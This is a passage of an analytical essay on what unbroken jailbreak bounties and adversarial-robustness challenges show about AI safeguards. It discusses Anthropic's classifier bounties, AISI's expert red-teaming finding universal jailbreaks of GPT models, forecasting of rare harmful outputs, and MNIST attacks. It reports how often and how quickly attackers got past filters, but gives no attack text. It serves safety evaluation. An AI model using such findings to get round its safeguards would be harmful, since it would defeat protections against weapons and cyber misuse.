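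A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To have a 90 percent chance of running for another 1,000, it would need to have already run for 9,000.

Applied to the bounty, the formula gives the filters a 56 percent chance of surviving another 3,700 hours of similar attack. If people attacked a released model for 1,000 hours a week, the filters would have about an 8 percent chance of surviving a year. Littlewood and Strigini admit that their starting assumption is unrealistic, and someone could defend higher figures if they had good reasons from outside the bounty to trust the filters.

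They use an example to show how strong the reasons would have to be. A buyer wants software with an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. For a clean test to satisfy the buyer, the buyer must already have believed that the software had about a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours, so the test raises that chance by only about four percentage points. The requirement they had in mind, for civil aircraft, was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Without strong prior beliefs, showing even odds of running that long would take a billion hours of clean testing, or about 114,000 years.

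Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. They reject later citations of the original paper as having set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible, but as tests get longer, other doubts matter more, such as whether the testing equipment works and whether the program that judges the results is right.

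Security challenges have the same problem. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the grader would wrongly reject every genuine break. Then *d* can't exceed 0.9, no matter how many people take part, and a starting probability of 0.90 can't fall below 0.47. Beyond a certain point, an organizer gains more by checking the grader than by recruiting more attackers.

Confidence that a system will survive for a very long time has to rest on the chance that it never fails, which corresponds to 1 − *p* in the update above. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues study how this chance should rise as software keeps working, but only for programs simple enough that they might be perfect. For a filter built from a language model, it is hard to justify more than a small value unless "never" covers only the period and the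 attackers in question.

### From a challenge to everyday use

Even a large challenge involves far fewer queries than a popular model receives in use. Researchers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public may send it billions a day. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, there is a 99 percent chance that 1,000 test attempts will all fail, but a million attempts will produce about ten successes.

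One remedy is to measure how close the failed attempts came, which a count of zero successes leaves out. In the bounty, only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 had one for the easiest. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the idea to individual queries. A language model's answers vary, so a query it refuses once may get a harmful answer if sent often enough. They call the chance that any one answer is harmful the query's elicitation probability, and estimate it by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular one.

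The danger comes mostly from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse ones. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to grow in a regular way, which they fit with the equation

$$-\log\left(-\log Q(n)\right) = \alpha + \beta \log n$$

They estimate *α* and *β* from the ten highest values in a small test and extend the line to larger *n*. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log Q$ by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0045 percent, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.034 percent. The forecast is about 0.6 percent for the worst query in 100,000 and about 1.7 percent for the worst in a million. This forecast can be made even if the test produced no harmful output.

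Jones and colleagues tried this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across their main tests of the worst query, the method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. They also found that the total risk can be high even if no single query is likely to succeed, because small chances add up over many attempts.

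*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how often a model produces harmful answers with far fewer samples than waiting for them to occur. The method steers the model so that harmful answers appear more often, then corrects mathematically for the steering to estimate the original model's rate.

A developer could apply these methods to the logs of an unbroken challenge by resending the failed inputs and measuring how close each came to working. This would help estimate the risk from people who repeat similar attempts on a much larger scale. It would be less useful for estimating the risk from people who learn from their failures and try something different. Jones and colleagues assume that the queries in the test and in later use come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt. They also checked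 their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, argues that a failure too rare to appear in random testing can become much more common when conditions change, and determined attackers change the conditions on purpose. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic so that it reflects what people are currently sending.

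## Do more attackers, better attackers or more time make survival stronger evidence?

Recruiting more attackers, recruiting more skilled ones, or keeping a challenge open longer can each raise the detection probability, but by very different amounts. Readers can rarely tell from the totals organizers publish which kind of effort a defense survived.

### People, hours and queries

Of Anthropic's two challenges in 2025, the public demo had almost twice as many participants as the invited bounty, but they each worked less than half as long, so the bounty was larger by total hours.

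Each measure can mislead. A headcount gives someone who sent fifteen queries the same weight as someone who worked for weeks. An hour spent repeating an old trick counts the same as an hour spent testing a new idea. Companies can count queries exactly, because every query passes through their servers, but a script can send thousands with little human effort.

Anthropic later tested several newer versions of its filters with paid volunteers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) compares the versions mainly on a per-query basis, because participants had tested some much more than others. In the test of the newest version, participants sent about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute. At that pace, many of the queries were probably automated or small variations on each other, so participants tried far fewer than 198,000 separate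 ideas.

The counting rules also affect these totals. The researchers estimated the hours from logs, as Sharma and colleagues had for the 2025 bounty, but used a different slot length, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable. To exclude people who were using the free access for something else, they counted queries only from users for whom the filters refused more than 5 percent of queries. This rule could also exclude a skilled attacker who rarely set off the filters.

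### When one person in 500 can succeed

Suppose that one person in 500 can break a particular defense and the other 499 never will, however long they try. The chance that 183 randomly chosen entrants, as many as were active in the bounty, include at least one capable person is

$$1-\left(\frac{499}{500}\right)^{183} \approx 0.31$$

In the other 69 percent of cases, none of the entrants can break the defense, so it survives whether they work for 4,720 hours or 47,200.

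If everyone were equally skilled, extra hours would make success much more likely. If each of the 183 people had the same small chance of success in every hour, and together they had a 31 percent chance in 4,720 hours, doubling the hours would raise that chance to 52 percent, and ten times the hours would raise it to 97 percent. But a clean record after 4,720 hours looks the same whether or not the attackers are equally skilled, so the organizers can't tell from the record alone whether keeping the challenge open would be worthwhile.

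Most challenges probably fall somewhere in between, because even capable people need time. Let *s* be the share of capable people, *n* the number of entrants, *h* the hours each one works, and *τ* the average time that a capable person needs. If capable people succeed at a constant rate while they work, the detection probability is

$$d = 1-\left[1-s\left(1-e^{-h/\tau}\right)\right]^n$$

As *h* grows, *d* approaches a ceiling of $1-(1-s)^n$, which depends only on how many people entered and what share of people are capable. The table gives *d* when one person in 500 is capable and a capable person needs 26 hours on average.

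| Hours per person | 183 entrants | 366 entrants | 732 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 21% | 37% | 60% |
| 52 | 27% | 47% | 72% |
| 104 | 30% | 51% | 76% |
| No limit | 31% | 52% | 77% |

A challenge with 183 people working 104 hours each totals about 19,000 hours, as does one with 732 people working 26 hours each. But the larger group has a 60 percent chance of finding the break and the smaller group only 30 percent, so reporting only the total hours would hide a twofold difference in that chance.

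Spreading the hours as thinly as possible isn't always best, because real attackers have to learn the system before they can break it. The formula leaves out this learning time, so it treats a capable person as able to succeed in the first minute. If learning the system takes ten hours, 4,720 people who each try for one hour will find nothing.

Organizers can also raise *s* by choosing who takes part. If screening raises the share of capable people from one in 500 to one in 100, the ceiling for 183 entrants rises from 31 to 84 percent, and at one in 50 it reaches 98 percent. Anthropic screened applicants for its 2025 bounty, but nobody knows how well the screening picked out people who could find a universal jailbreak, since no participant found one.

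Attackers in real contests differ widely in skill. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, only one of the three people who attempted every scenario did better than an automated search.

### What a larger prize buys

Companies pay outsiders for finding ordinary software flaws, and their records show how a bigger reward affects who takes part. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies a natural experiment at Google. In July 2024, after more than ten years with little change, Google raised the top reward in its main program from $31,337 to $101,010 but left the rewards for its least sensitive products unchanged. The study covers 957 security bugs that 487 people found at Google from January 2023 to December 2024.

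After the increase, people found about 13 more bugs a month, a rise of 37 percent. Wang and colleagues could not establish that the higher rewards caused this overall rise, but the evidence is better for the most valuable bugs. They measured the response with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in bugs found divided by the percentage change in average payment. Bugs with exceptionally good reports went from 1.5 a month to 4.7, an increase of 211 percent, while the average payment for them rose by 157 percent. The elasticity is therefore

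$$\frac{211}{157} \approx 1.34$$

though the 95 percent interval runs from 0.36 to 5.39. For all bugs that reviewers rated high or critical in severity, the elasticity was only 0.24. Two other Google programs, which kept their rewards the same, saw no significant change in any type of bug.

After the rewards rose, about as many people submitted their first report each month as before, but a small group of these newcomers found many more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Existing participants also turned toward more valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across a bug while using Google's products and will report it for any reasonable payment, while a few professionals go where the pay is highest.

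The larger reward seems to have raised *s* and *h* in the formula but not *n*. Someone who looked only at headcount would have concluded that the extra money had no effect.

The result also qualifies Schneier's doubts about prizes, since a large enough reward did attract skilled people. But Google pays for each bug and has many products to search, so a good researcher can expect to earn something. Competing for a single prize for a universal jailbreak is a much riskier use of a professional's time. Anthropic reduced this risk in its newer bounties by paying more for each additional question answered, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000. At Schneier's 1998 rate of $125 an hour, which is less than an expert would charge today, a one-in-ten chance of $35,000 would pay for 28 hours of work. Successful attackers on these filters reported spending close to that long.

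Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, studied a period before AI tools became common in bug hunting. They note that in 2025 people began using these tools to write reports, and that the many poor reports sometimes put a critical load on reviewers. A challenge open to everyone has the same problem. Recruiting more people can lower the chance that a successful attack is recorded, because reviewers may miss it among thousands of worthless entries.

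### Four versions of Anthropic's filters

*Constitutional Classifiers++* shows how hard it can be to compare defenses even with hundreds of thousands of queries. It covers four designs:

- Separate filters for the question and the answer, as in the 2025 system.
- A combined filter that reads the answer together with the question.
- A two-stage filter, in which a cheap model screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model.
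- A probe-based filter, which replaces the cheap model with a simple calculation on the chatbot's own internal signals, and uses that calculation in the final decision too.

Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if at least six of its answers met the 2025 bounty's standard for detail, and as universal if all eight did. The intervals in the table are calculated from the counts.

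| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | 95% interval for the rate | Universal jailbreaks | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 1.00 to 3.20 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| Combined filter | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.11 to 3.20 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.29 to 2.05 | 0 | 33 hours on average for all five |
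| Probe-based filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.81 | 0 | 30 hours |

The intervals assume that discoveries follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. If a test produces *μ* discoveries on average, the chance of seeing at most *k* is

$$P(\text{at most } k) = e^{-\mu}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{\mu^i}{i!}$$

The upper limit is the value of *μ* that gives a 2.5 percent chance of at most *k* discoveries. For the probe-based filter *k* is 1, so $e^{-\mu}(1+\mu)=0.025$ and *μ* = 5.57. Dividing by 198,000 queries gives 2.81 discoveries per 100,000 queries. The lower limit is the value of *μ* that gives a 2.5 percent chance of at least *k* discoveries.

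The measured rate for the probe-based filter is about a quarter of the rate for the separate filters, but the two intervals overlap from 1.00 to 2.81. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, so the counts need a direct comparison. The two tests produced 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in 893,000 queries. The probe-based filter received 22 percent of those queries and had one of the vulnerabilities. If both designs were equally weak, it would have had at most one about 15 percent of the time.

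The test was too small to separate these two designs clearly. Even if participants had found nothing in 198,000 queries, the upper limit on the probe-based filter's rate would have been 1.86 per 100,000, almost exactly the measured rate for the separate filters.

There is better evidence that the three newer designs as a group improved on the older one. Together they had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate. If all the designs were equally weak, a difference this large in favor of the newer ones would occur by chance about 4.5 percent of the time.

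Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the probe-based filter, so it was unbroken in the strict sense, but the table suggests that this alone establishes little. Universal jailbreaks for the separate filters turned up at a rate of 4 in 695,000 queries. At that rate, a defense no better than the old one would survive the probe-based filter's 198,000 queries about 32 percent of the time. The estimated detection probability is therefore 0.68, and surviving the test lowers a starting probability of 0.90 that the filter is breakable only to 0.74.

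These calculations assume that discoveries are independent, which is doubtful because participants differ in skill. If one talented participant found several of the 13 vulnerabilities in the separate filters, the total depended heavily on that person taking part, and the intervals would be too narrow.

The rules also changed between tests. For the two-stage and probe-based filters, Anthropic raised the maximum reward, replaced four of the eight questions, and showed participants the old questions and their grading criteria. These changes should have made attacks easier, so the low rates look more impressive. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that got answers to fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that got only six or seven answers.

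The discovery times are less informative than they look. Participants reported their own times, and the averages leave out anyone who would have succeeded with another month of work. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the fastest discovery for the probe-based filter took 30 hours, longer than the fastest for any other design. But that was the only discovery for that filter. The fastest of thirteen discoveries for one filter will usually take less time than a single discovery for another, even if both filters are equally hard to break.

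The times are more useful for showing how little of the total effort produced universal jailbreaks. If participants attacked the separate filters at the pace of the last test, about 114 queries an hour, they spent around 6,100 hours. The four universal jailbreaks took a reported 108 hours, less than 2 percent of that total. This is a rough estimate, but it is consistent with only a few participants being able to succeed.

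### Experts against crowds

The clearest evidence about attackers' skill is in a footnote to the results for the two-stage filter. Participants in the bounty sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues note that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though only with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't give the number of experts or the hours spent, so we can't compare how much work the two groups did. Still, the bounty missed attacks that other people could find at the time.

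This should also lower confidence in the result for the probe-based filter. That filter survived a bounty with about a third as many queries as the one in which attackers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter. Without a comparable attempt by experts, its survival can't be much stronger evidence than the two-stage filter's was before the experts tried.

By agreement with leading AI companies, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pose as attackers and report what they find. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares how long its experts needed to get answers about biological misuse from two models released six months apart. On the earlier model, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method. On the later one, getting such answers took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI had found universal jailbreaks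 for every system it had tested.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Davies shows that the times vary just as much between companies and subjects. Jailbreaking recent models from different companies took anywhere from about 30 minutes to five hours. One model took about five hours for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies calls these times a "pretty rough metric", but he attributes the large gains more to companies' deliberate work on defenses than to smarter models.

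Developers publish results for 2026 models in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safeguards. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

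OpenAI and AISI went through several rounds of attack and repair on GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Unlike an ordinary attacker, AISI could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy, and saw immediately how the filters had labeled each attempt. A break with this access doesn't show that an outsider could do the same within hours. But if AISI had failed, its access would have made that failure stronger evidence for the defense, because experts who can see this much and still find nothing have probably ruled out many possible attacks.

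A count of expert hours also leaves out preparation. Four private organizations tested GPT-5.6 too, and OpenAI says testers like these bring knowledge and techniques from earlier models. Someone who breaks a new safeguard in six hours may be drawing on two years of full-time practice. Six hours from an expert therefore represent much more effort than six hours from a newcomer, and nobody has a reliable way to convert one into the other.

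Computer time is even harder to convert into evidence of robustness. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best one let the model complete 10 percent of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI then reduced this to zero. AISI's experts still broke the safeguards in every round. If OpenAI had published only its own search, the safeguards would have seemed much stronger than AISI's results showed.

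OpenAI reports that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5 percent of requests on the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family. This is a large improvement against the attacks in those tests, but it doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a new attack.

Whether an expert's success should worry a developer depends on the threat model. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. If a safeguard only has to stop novices who work alone, a crowd of ordinary participants may represent the likely attackers better than AISI does. But if experts fail, novices will almost certainly fail too. There is little reason to expect experts to fail just because a thousand novices did. A developer who can run only one test will therefore usually get stronger evidence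 from a few proven experts than from a large crowd.

### Two effects of time

A longer challenge gives people more hours to use the methods they already know. It also leaves more time for someone to invent a new method or for better tools to appear. Either can break a defense, but on different timescales.

Known methods usually yield less over time, because attackers try the obvious ideas first, then variations on them, and eventually run out. Anthropic's demo probably ended before that point, since nobody passed all its questions until the sixth day. The plateau on the white-box MNIST leaderboard suggests that entrants there had nearly run out of ideas.

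New attack methods appear over time, however many hours people have already spent. For example, a newly applied theorem broke SIKE after eleven years of expert study. In February 2026, according to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated attack that took months of research succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers on accounts that were exempt from bans. A one-week demo would have been too short for that research.

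A simple model shows how little a short challenge can reveal about new methods. If methods that can break a defense arrive at an average rate of *ν* per year, the chance that at least one arrives within *T* years is

$$1-e^{-\nu T}$$

Suppose a new method that can break the defense arrives every two years on average, so that *ν* is 0.5 per year. The chance that one arrives during a three-month challenge is 12 percent. Even if attackers find every break that known methods allow, the defense has a 39 percent chance of becoming breakable in the year after the challenge.

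The challenge also can't provide a good estimate of *ν*. By the rule of three, three months without a break are consistent with new methods arriving up to twelve times a year. Doubling the number of participants would not change that limit much, because it doesn't make the challenge longer. Some participants might invent a method, especially if the prize is large, but most will use methods that exist when the challenge opens.

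A challenge of fixed length can therefore measure how well a defense resists the methods and tools of its time, but not how long that resistance will last. Hardly anyone seems to have tried to pick Bramah's lock before Hobbs, so its survival until then was little evidence of either.

Stronger AI systems could make new attacks appear faster. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete on their own was doubling about every eight months, and AISI has since reported a faster pace. Those tasks are not jailbreaks, and OpenAI's search on GPT-5.6 shows that a search can use a great deal of computation and still miss what experts find. But if AI systems become good at finding jailbreaks, attackers will be able to cheaply buy as much effort as a large bounty attracts. A defense that survived several thousand hours of human effort in 2025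 might then face that much effort every day.

The effect of time is hard to isolate because defenders improve too. Davies says that in two years of testing, attackers have developed more sophisticated methods every time defenders made progress. OpenAI changed its safeguards between AISI's rounds, so AISI's repeated success shows that attackers kept up with the repairs, but not how quickly an unchanged safeguard would weaken.

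To measure that, someone has to keep one version fixed and attack it again with later methods. The Madry group did this when it left the same MNIST network open to attack until 2022. An AI company could do something similar by keeping a copy of each filter that survived a challenge and giving outside experts access to it a year later. Breaking it with a method developed after the challenge would be evidence about how quickly new methods defeat such filters, while breaking it with a method that was already public during the challenge would show that the original participants had missed a working attack.

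## How far does the result reach beyond the rules?

An unbroken challenge supports a claim about one combination of system, attacker access, attacks, and win condition. If any of the four changes, the claim needs a separate argument.

A result carries over to new rules if the old rules already allowed every attack that the new ones allow. For example, an attacker who may change each pixel of an image by up to 0.2 can't do anything that an attacker with a limit of 0.3 couldn't, so a network's robust accuracy is at least as high under the smaller limit. If the new rules allow other attacks, the result may not carry over. The MNIST network that Madry and colleagues opened to attack in 2017 is a clear example.

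### Four ways to measure a change

The MNIST challenge limited how much an attacker could change any single pixel. This is only one way to measure the size of a change. If an attacker adds $\delta_i$ to pixel *i*, the four common measures are:

- L-infinity, the largest change to any pixel: $\max_i |\delta_i|$
- L1, the total of all the changes: $\sum_i |\delta_i|$
- L2, the straight-line distance between the two images: $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$
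- L0, the number of pixels changed, by whatever amount.

One attacker might shift all 784 pixels of a digit image by 0.3, which spreads a gray haze over it, while another might turn four black pixels white.

| Measure | Haze over the whole image | Four white dots |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.3 | 1 |
| L1 | 235.2 | 4 |
| L2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| L0 | 784 | 4 |

The challenge allowed the haze and ruled out the dots, although the dots are a much smaller change by the usual measures other than L-infinity. The result does extend to small changes in L2. The L-infinity size of a change is never larger than its L2 size, so a network that withstands every change of up to 0.3 in L-infinity also withstands every change of up to 0.3 in L2. The four dots measure 2 in L2, which is well outside that limit.

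### The MNIST network under other measures

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the 0.3 limit, which they considered unrealistic. (This is not the Sharma who led Anthropic's work on classifiers.) Their attack is designed to keep the L1 and L2 sizes small, even if a few pixels change completely. They altered 1,000 test digits to fool three ordinary networks of the same design, then tested the altered digits on the defended network. At one setting, the attack fooled the defended network on 94.5 percent of the digits, with an average L1 size of 34. The standard search, PGD, could fool it on 99.9 percent, but only with an average L1 size of 270.

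Sharma and Chen argue that their changes barely affect how the digits look, but they judged this by eye. The images they print come from a gentler setting that fooled the network on only 39.9 percent of the digits.

Schott and colleagues (2018) made a more systematic comparison in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. They attacked the released network and several others with many methods, and counted a digit as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. The table gives the resulting accuracy for each network. The last column gives the number of changed pixels at which the network misclassified half the digits.

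| Network | No attack | L-infinity up to 0.3 | L2 up to 1.5 | L0 up to 12 | Pixels needed for half the digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% | 9 |
| Ordinary network with pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% | 11 |
| Madry group's network | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% | 4 |
| Schott and colleagues' network | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% | 22 |
| The same, with pixels rounded to black or white | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% | 36 |

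An attacker who could change any 12 pixels fooled the Madry group's network on essentially every digit. Four pixels were enough for half of them, compared with nine for the ordinary network, so by this measure, called L0, the defended network was weaker than one with no defense. The training helped somewhat under L2, where the defended network kept 35 percent accuracy and the ordinary one kept 8. Schott and colleagues at first described the defended network as highly susceptible under both measures. In the conference version of their abstract, they separated the two and claimed that it was worse than undefended networks only for L0.

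Schott and colleagues also claimed that the defense was not much better than simple binarization, which means rounding every pixel to black or white before an ordinary network sees it. Whether that is fair depends on the measure. To fool either network on half the digits, an attacker needed changes of about 0.34 per pixel. But at the challenge's limit of 0.3, the Madry group's network kept 88 percent accuracy, while the binarized one kept 64 percent. The group had trained its network for exactly that limit. Schott and colleagues point out that at 0.35 the last network in the table would have beaten it easily, so a slightly different rule would have changed which defense looked best.

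Rounding can't fully explain why the Madry group's network was so sensitive to a few large changes, even though its first layer had learned to do something similar. Fooling the binarized network took eleven changed pixels, more than the ordinary network required, so something else in the adversarial training must have contributed.

The evidence from gradient attacks doesn't carry over between measures either. The Madry group had reported that fooling the network on half the digits took an L2 change of more than 5, but Schott and colleagues needed only 1.4. Schott's gradient-based L2 attacks left the network with at least 88 percent accuracy, while an attack that used only the network's final answers reduced this to 37 percent. The Madry group's conjecture that nothing based on gradients would do much better than PGD held up through years of attacks under L-infinity. Someone who relied on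 gradient attacks under L2 would have seen a similar plateau and overestimated the network's robustness by a wide margin.

The same caution applies to Schott and colleagues' own network. They tested it themselves, and they acknowledge that its structure prevents attackers from computing gradients directly, which might have made it look stronger than it is. They released the network so that others could try to break it.

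None of these attacks contradicts the Madry group's claim, which was only that the defense is robust under L-infinity. But a real attacker has no reason to respect that limit, so the network's long survival gives little assurance against attackers who alter a few pixels heavily.

### When the correct answer changes

The challenge's rule also has a problem with changes inside its limit, because it assumes that none of them alters what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested that assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They took 100 random test digits and moved each one toward a similar-looking digit of another kind, so that a 3 might start to resemble a 5. Then they asked 40 people to label the altered digits, mixed in with unaltered ones.

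For 21 of the 100 images altered at the challenge's limit of 0.3, at least 70 percent of the people who labeled the image agreed on a new digit. A good classifier should change its answer on these images too. The ordinary network agreed with people on 33 percent of them, and the Madry group's network agreed on none. It had learned in training to ignore changes of this size, including those that turned one digit into another.

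The challenge scored every answer against the original label, so a classifier that always chose the same label as people would have been marked wrong on those 21 images. Its robust accuracy could therefore be at most about 79 percent, below the 88 percent that the network kept. Because the sample had only 100 images, the true ceiling could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 87 percent. Even so, part of the network's high score probably comes from insensitivity to changes that people notice.

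A mathematical proof has the same limitation. Tramèr and colleagues tested another MNIST network, which was proven to classify at least 87 percent of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On their 100 altered images at that limit, it gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof correctly showed that the network's answer would stay the same, but on these images the answer should have changed.

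Tightening the limit helps only partly. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against larger and larger changes, and with each step the networks agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Even networks trained against changes smaller than 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one. Numerical size is a poor guide to meaning. In one example, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is the same size of change in L2 as adding random noise that hardly anyone would notice. They also prove that a distance measure that always matched human judgment would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, so organizers can't expect to find a limit that allows only harmless changes.

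The problem is probably smaller for the CIFAR-10 challenge. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25 on the 0-to-255 scale reliably fooled people who labeled CIFAR-10 photographs, but the challenge allowed changes of at most 8.

### The filters that survived the bounty

Language-model challenges set no limit on pixel changes, but they test an equally specific system. The filters that survived Anthropic's invited bounty refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made Anthropic's researchers doubt that they were practical to deploy. A filter that refused every message would survive any challenge of this kind, so a result means little to a buyer unless the organizers also report how many harmless requests the defense refuses.

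Anthropic later built a more practical version for the same subject, which refused about 1.74 percent of ordinary traffic. To compare the two versions, Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of the bounty's queries on several systems. A model with ordinary safety training but no filters gave a passing answer to about 14 percent of them. That rate fell to 0.5 percent with the bounty's filters and was lower still with the newer ones.

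This is encouraging, but it doesn't count as surviving a second challenge, because participants had written those queries to get past the old filters and nobody in the bounty had attacked the new ones. The queries were also poor tests, since even a model with no safety training gave passing answers to only about 16 percent of them, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get them through. Sharma and colleagues accept that the comparison may not be fully representative. Cunningham and colleagues later reported that filters of this generation had a weakness because they checked answers in isolation, which the bounty's success hadn't ruled out.

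The result also depends on what counts as the system. Customers get the filters and the surrounding software together, and if the system includes both, the report that Anthropic excluded because of a software fault was a break. Sharma and colleagues themselves recommend testing both.

A filter that reads an answer as it appears can act too late, even when it has no fault. In one automated test of the later chemical-weapons filters, Sharma and colleagues cut each blocked answer at the point where the filter would have stopped it. In 117 of 10,000 attempts, the user would already have seen harmful information. A tally of blocked answers would have counted these attempts as successes for the defense.

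### Partial answers

Nine reports in the bounty gave passing answers to more than six of the ten questions, with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. No report answered more than five questions in full detail, and the most successful participant answered six in full detail across all their reports.

These counts could be too high or too low. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had found weaknesses in the grading rather than in the filters. But Anthropic paid for an answer once it reached half the detail, so participants had no financial reason to push for more, and the full-detail counts may understate what they could have obtained.

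On the day Anthropic announced the results, programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) objected to the win condition. He was disappointed that the company had asked for a single universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have "demonstrated concerning gaps in their proposed protection."

Sharma and colleagues answer that a jailbreak working on only a few questions would leave a non-expert stuck partway through a long technical process. Anthropic later repeated that universal jailbreaks pose the greatest risk of real-world harm. That may well be true, but it doesn't contradict Willison's point, because partial jailbreaks could pose a smaller risk that is still worth knowing about.

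### Ten steps at 60 percent

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show why many steps matter. A person must complete *N* steps, and failing at any one of them ends the attempt. Because their best participant got six of ten answers in full detail, they assume a 60 percent chance of a fully detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting full detail on all ten is

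$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6 percent.

This isn't quite the chance of completing the process, because an incomplete answer may be enough. The model gives a person a 95 percent chance of completing a step with full detail and a 50 percent chance with half the detail, and assumes that the attacker always gets at least half. The chance of completing one step is therefore

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

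and the chance of completing ten is $0.77^{10}$, or about 7 percent. With an unrestricted model it would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent, so the filters make success roughly eight times less likely.

Sharma and colleagues emphasize a much larger effect, a reduction of about five orders of magnitude, for a process with 50 steps. The benefit in this model depends heavily on the number of steps, so it shrinks for anyone who needs less help. Someone who already knows how to do seven of the ten steps would succeed 46 percent of the time with the filters and 86 percent without them. For that person, a partial jailbreak that covers the three missing steps is nearly as good as a universal one.

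The 60 percent figure is also uncertain, since it comes from one person's results on ten questions. If those questions were a random sample of the steps a real attacker would face, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 88 percent. The chance of full detail on all ten steps would then be about 27 percent. Sharma and colleagues used their best participant's results to be cautious, and they describe the model as an illustration, not an estimate.

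The table shows how much the 0.6 percent figure depends on two other assumptions: that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets one try at each. The average chance of success on a first try is 60 percent in every row.

| Assumption | Chance of full detail on all ten steps |
|---|---|
| Independent steps, one try each | 0.6% |
| Every process has five easy steps (90%) and five hard ones (30%) | 0.1% |
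| Half of all processes have only easy steps, half only hard ones | 17% |
| One method either works on every step or on none | 60% |
| Independent steps, two independent tries each | 17% |
| Independent steps, three independent tries each | 52% |

Uneven difficulty therefore helps the defender if every process includes a few very hard steps, since those protect against nearly everyone, but hurts if some processes consist mostly of easy steps, since an attacker can choose one of those. The bounty's questions differed greatly in difficulty, but ten questions can't show how easy and hard steps are distributed across real processes.

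The rows with extra tries probably overstate what an attacker gains from repetition. The best participant's six answers already came from several reports combined, and four questions still hadn't yielded full detail. More attempts with the same methods might fail on the same four. A second try also does little for a novice who can't recognize a good answer.

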